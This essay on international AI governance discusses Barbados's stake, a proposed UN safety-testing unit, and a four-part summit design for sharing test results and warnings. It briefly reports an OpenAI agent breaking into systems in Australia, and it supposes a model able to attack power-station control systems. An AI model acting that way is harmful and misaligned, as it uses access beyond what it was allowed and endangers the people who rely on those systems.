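Barbados has no chip factories to bargain with, so Mia Mottley argues from its exposure to decisions made elsewhere. At the Bridgetown summit, she warned that inequality will grow if the ability to develop and govern AI stays with a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Xinhua reports that she wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

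Her demand for a "kill switch" shows why small states need more than one kind of agreement. A switch that cuts off a model the government has bought would be useful if that model malfunctioned. If a standards group required developers to provide one, every customer would get it without bargaining for it. But the switch would not stop an agent that breaks in from outside, as OpenAI's did in Australia. For that, Barbados would need a warning and a rule on who pays for the damage.

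In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, a podcast interview with Goldberg, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill gave a more practical reason for including such countries. He said that any AI can pose risks, not only the newest models, if people use it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. For example, a hospital can harm patients by using an old chatbot that misunderstands their language. Local staff are more likely to notice this than testers in London or San Francisco, so their governments can report problems that those testers may miss.

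A country exposed to the risks of AI is entitled to be heard and warned, but not to see dangerous test prompts, which most governments would have no use for.

### Safety tests for 191 more countries

In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, asked why the other 191 UN members should not also have the assurance that American and British safety tests provide. He proposed a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing UN facilities such as the International Computing Centre. AI companies would extend their voluntary agreements in Washington and London to this unit. He thought the companies would gain a guarantee to show customers elsewhere and would not need a separate deal with each country.

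The plan is cheap and needs no treaty. Its weak point is that a company could decline the invitation to give access, or its government could tell it to decline. Accascina replies that an arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union also looked impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. But neither superpower had to open its own weapons plants to the new agency. A UN testing unit would need access to the most valuable products of American and Chinese companies.

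The unit could start smaller, by testing models that are already public in languages the companies neglect and passing on the conclusions of the American and British institutes. Trager and colleagues suggest a related service, in which the organization they propose would monitor companies for states that cannot afford a regulator. Either arrangement would let a small country meet a demanding standard without hiring its own specialists.

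### Do large meetings dilute the agenda?

The usual objection to such a broad membership is that safety becomes one subject among many, as it did in Paris and New Delhi. Ho and colleagues also expect it to slow the writing of standards, and suggest that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first.

Gill said the wider agenda in Bridgetown was deliberate. Many governments come to these meetings to get technology and might not come to discuss safety alone. The two subjects also overlap, because a country without computers or trained staff cannot test AI systems.

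A stronger reply is that adding countries dilutes a summit's focus on safety mainly when everyone has to agree on one text. A hundred governments can argue about access to AI without changing the test methods that ten others have adopted. Ministers still have limited time, so a host has to reserve sessions for safety. Ho and colleagues warn that deciding everything within a small group of aligned countries may make it harder to recruit others later.

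### A summit in four parts

Suppose a government wants to include almost everyone without showing everyone the same documents. It could divide the work like this:

| Part | Who takes part | Condition of entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open plenary | Any UN member, with companies, scientists and civil society | Registration | A debate on the scientific assessment |
| Closed circle | About ten governments | Skilled testers, secure computers and the trust of the other members | Confidential test results and public conclusions |
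| US–China channel | The two governments | Their own agreement | Urgent warnings |
| Standards group | Any state that qualifies | A law on incident reporting, a regulator that can stop a release, and reviews by other members | Common minimum rules |

Now imagine that British testers find that an unreleased American model can break into the control systems of power stations.

1. A second institute in the closed circle repeats the test. The company postpones the release.
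2. Washington tells Beijing what kind of attack the model can carry out, but not how. A Chinese laboratory may have a similar model within months.
3. The summit's secretariat tells every government which control systems are at risk and how to repair them.
4. The standards group adds the test to those its members require before a release.
5. At the next plenary, scientists explain the case, and governments that could not make the repairs ask for help.

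Barbados needs the notice about repairs but not the prompts. China can learn of a danger from the notice without learning how to reproduce it. The notice has to go out the same day, and a plenary that meets once a year cannot send it, so the design depends on a small permanent office, which the summits do not have.

The other parts mostly exist already. The UN's Global Dialogue could serve as the plenary, and Finlay writes that 170 countries took part in its first meeting. The ten members of the institutes' network could form the closed circle, and the two powers have announced their channel. The standards group is missing. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of such a body within six months of the first summit, but after more than three years governments still have not agreed.

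Its founders could start from existing texts. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to assemble a common baseline from the OECD's principles, the promises companies made in Seoul, the technical standards engineers use and other such documents. They also suggest that a few countries test together whether their rules are compatible, and publish what they learn. Financial regulators already run similar cross-border trials of new products.

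If membership depended on conduct, China or the United States could join the standards group whenever it was willing. Requiring every member to have its own testing institute would exclude most countries, so the group should accept tests by a shared unit. The design includes no inspectors, so if the two countries ever agreed on a training limit, they would need another group that included the chip-making jurisdictions.

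### Where the design could fail

Governments in the plenary would know that others were discussing the most important results in a meeting closed to them. In 2023 a Chinese state newspaper complained about similar treatment. Published conditions can make the standards group fairer, but entry to the closed circle would still depend on the trust of its members, who can refuse without giving reasons. Trager and colleagues recommend that the board of the organization they propose include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts, and civil society. They also warn that some members might use such a body to learn technical secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA.

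Several bodies could do the same work. Yoshua Bengio's panel and the UN panel both already summarise research on AI, and the institutes' network, the Paris Call and António Guterres's proposed framework all involve common approaches to testing. Companies might have to answer the same questions several times. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, bars countries that take part in its certification systems from repeating each other's tests. AI regulators could adopt the same rule, but only if they trusted each other's testers.

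Attending four groups also costs more than attending one. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow them all, so the smallest countries could lose influence in a system meant to include them. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund for participation, like the one that supports the IPCC, but it would pay for travel more easily than for expertise.

The closed circle would depend heavily on the American government. If the government stopped companies from sharing models with foreign testers, as it cut off foreign users in June 2026, the other members could do little more than examine models that anyone can download.

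Dividing the work may also make bargains harder. China might accept checks on its data centres in return for chips, and poorer countries might accept strict rules in return for access to AI. Negotiators cannot easily make these trades if different groups handle chips, checks and access, so heads of government would have to connect them. Gill listed three occasions in 2027: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, the Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but not Taiwan or Barbados. Barbados would have to rely on others to speak for it.
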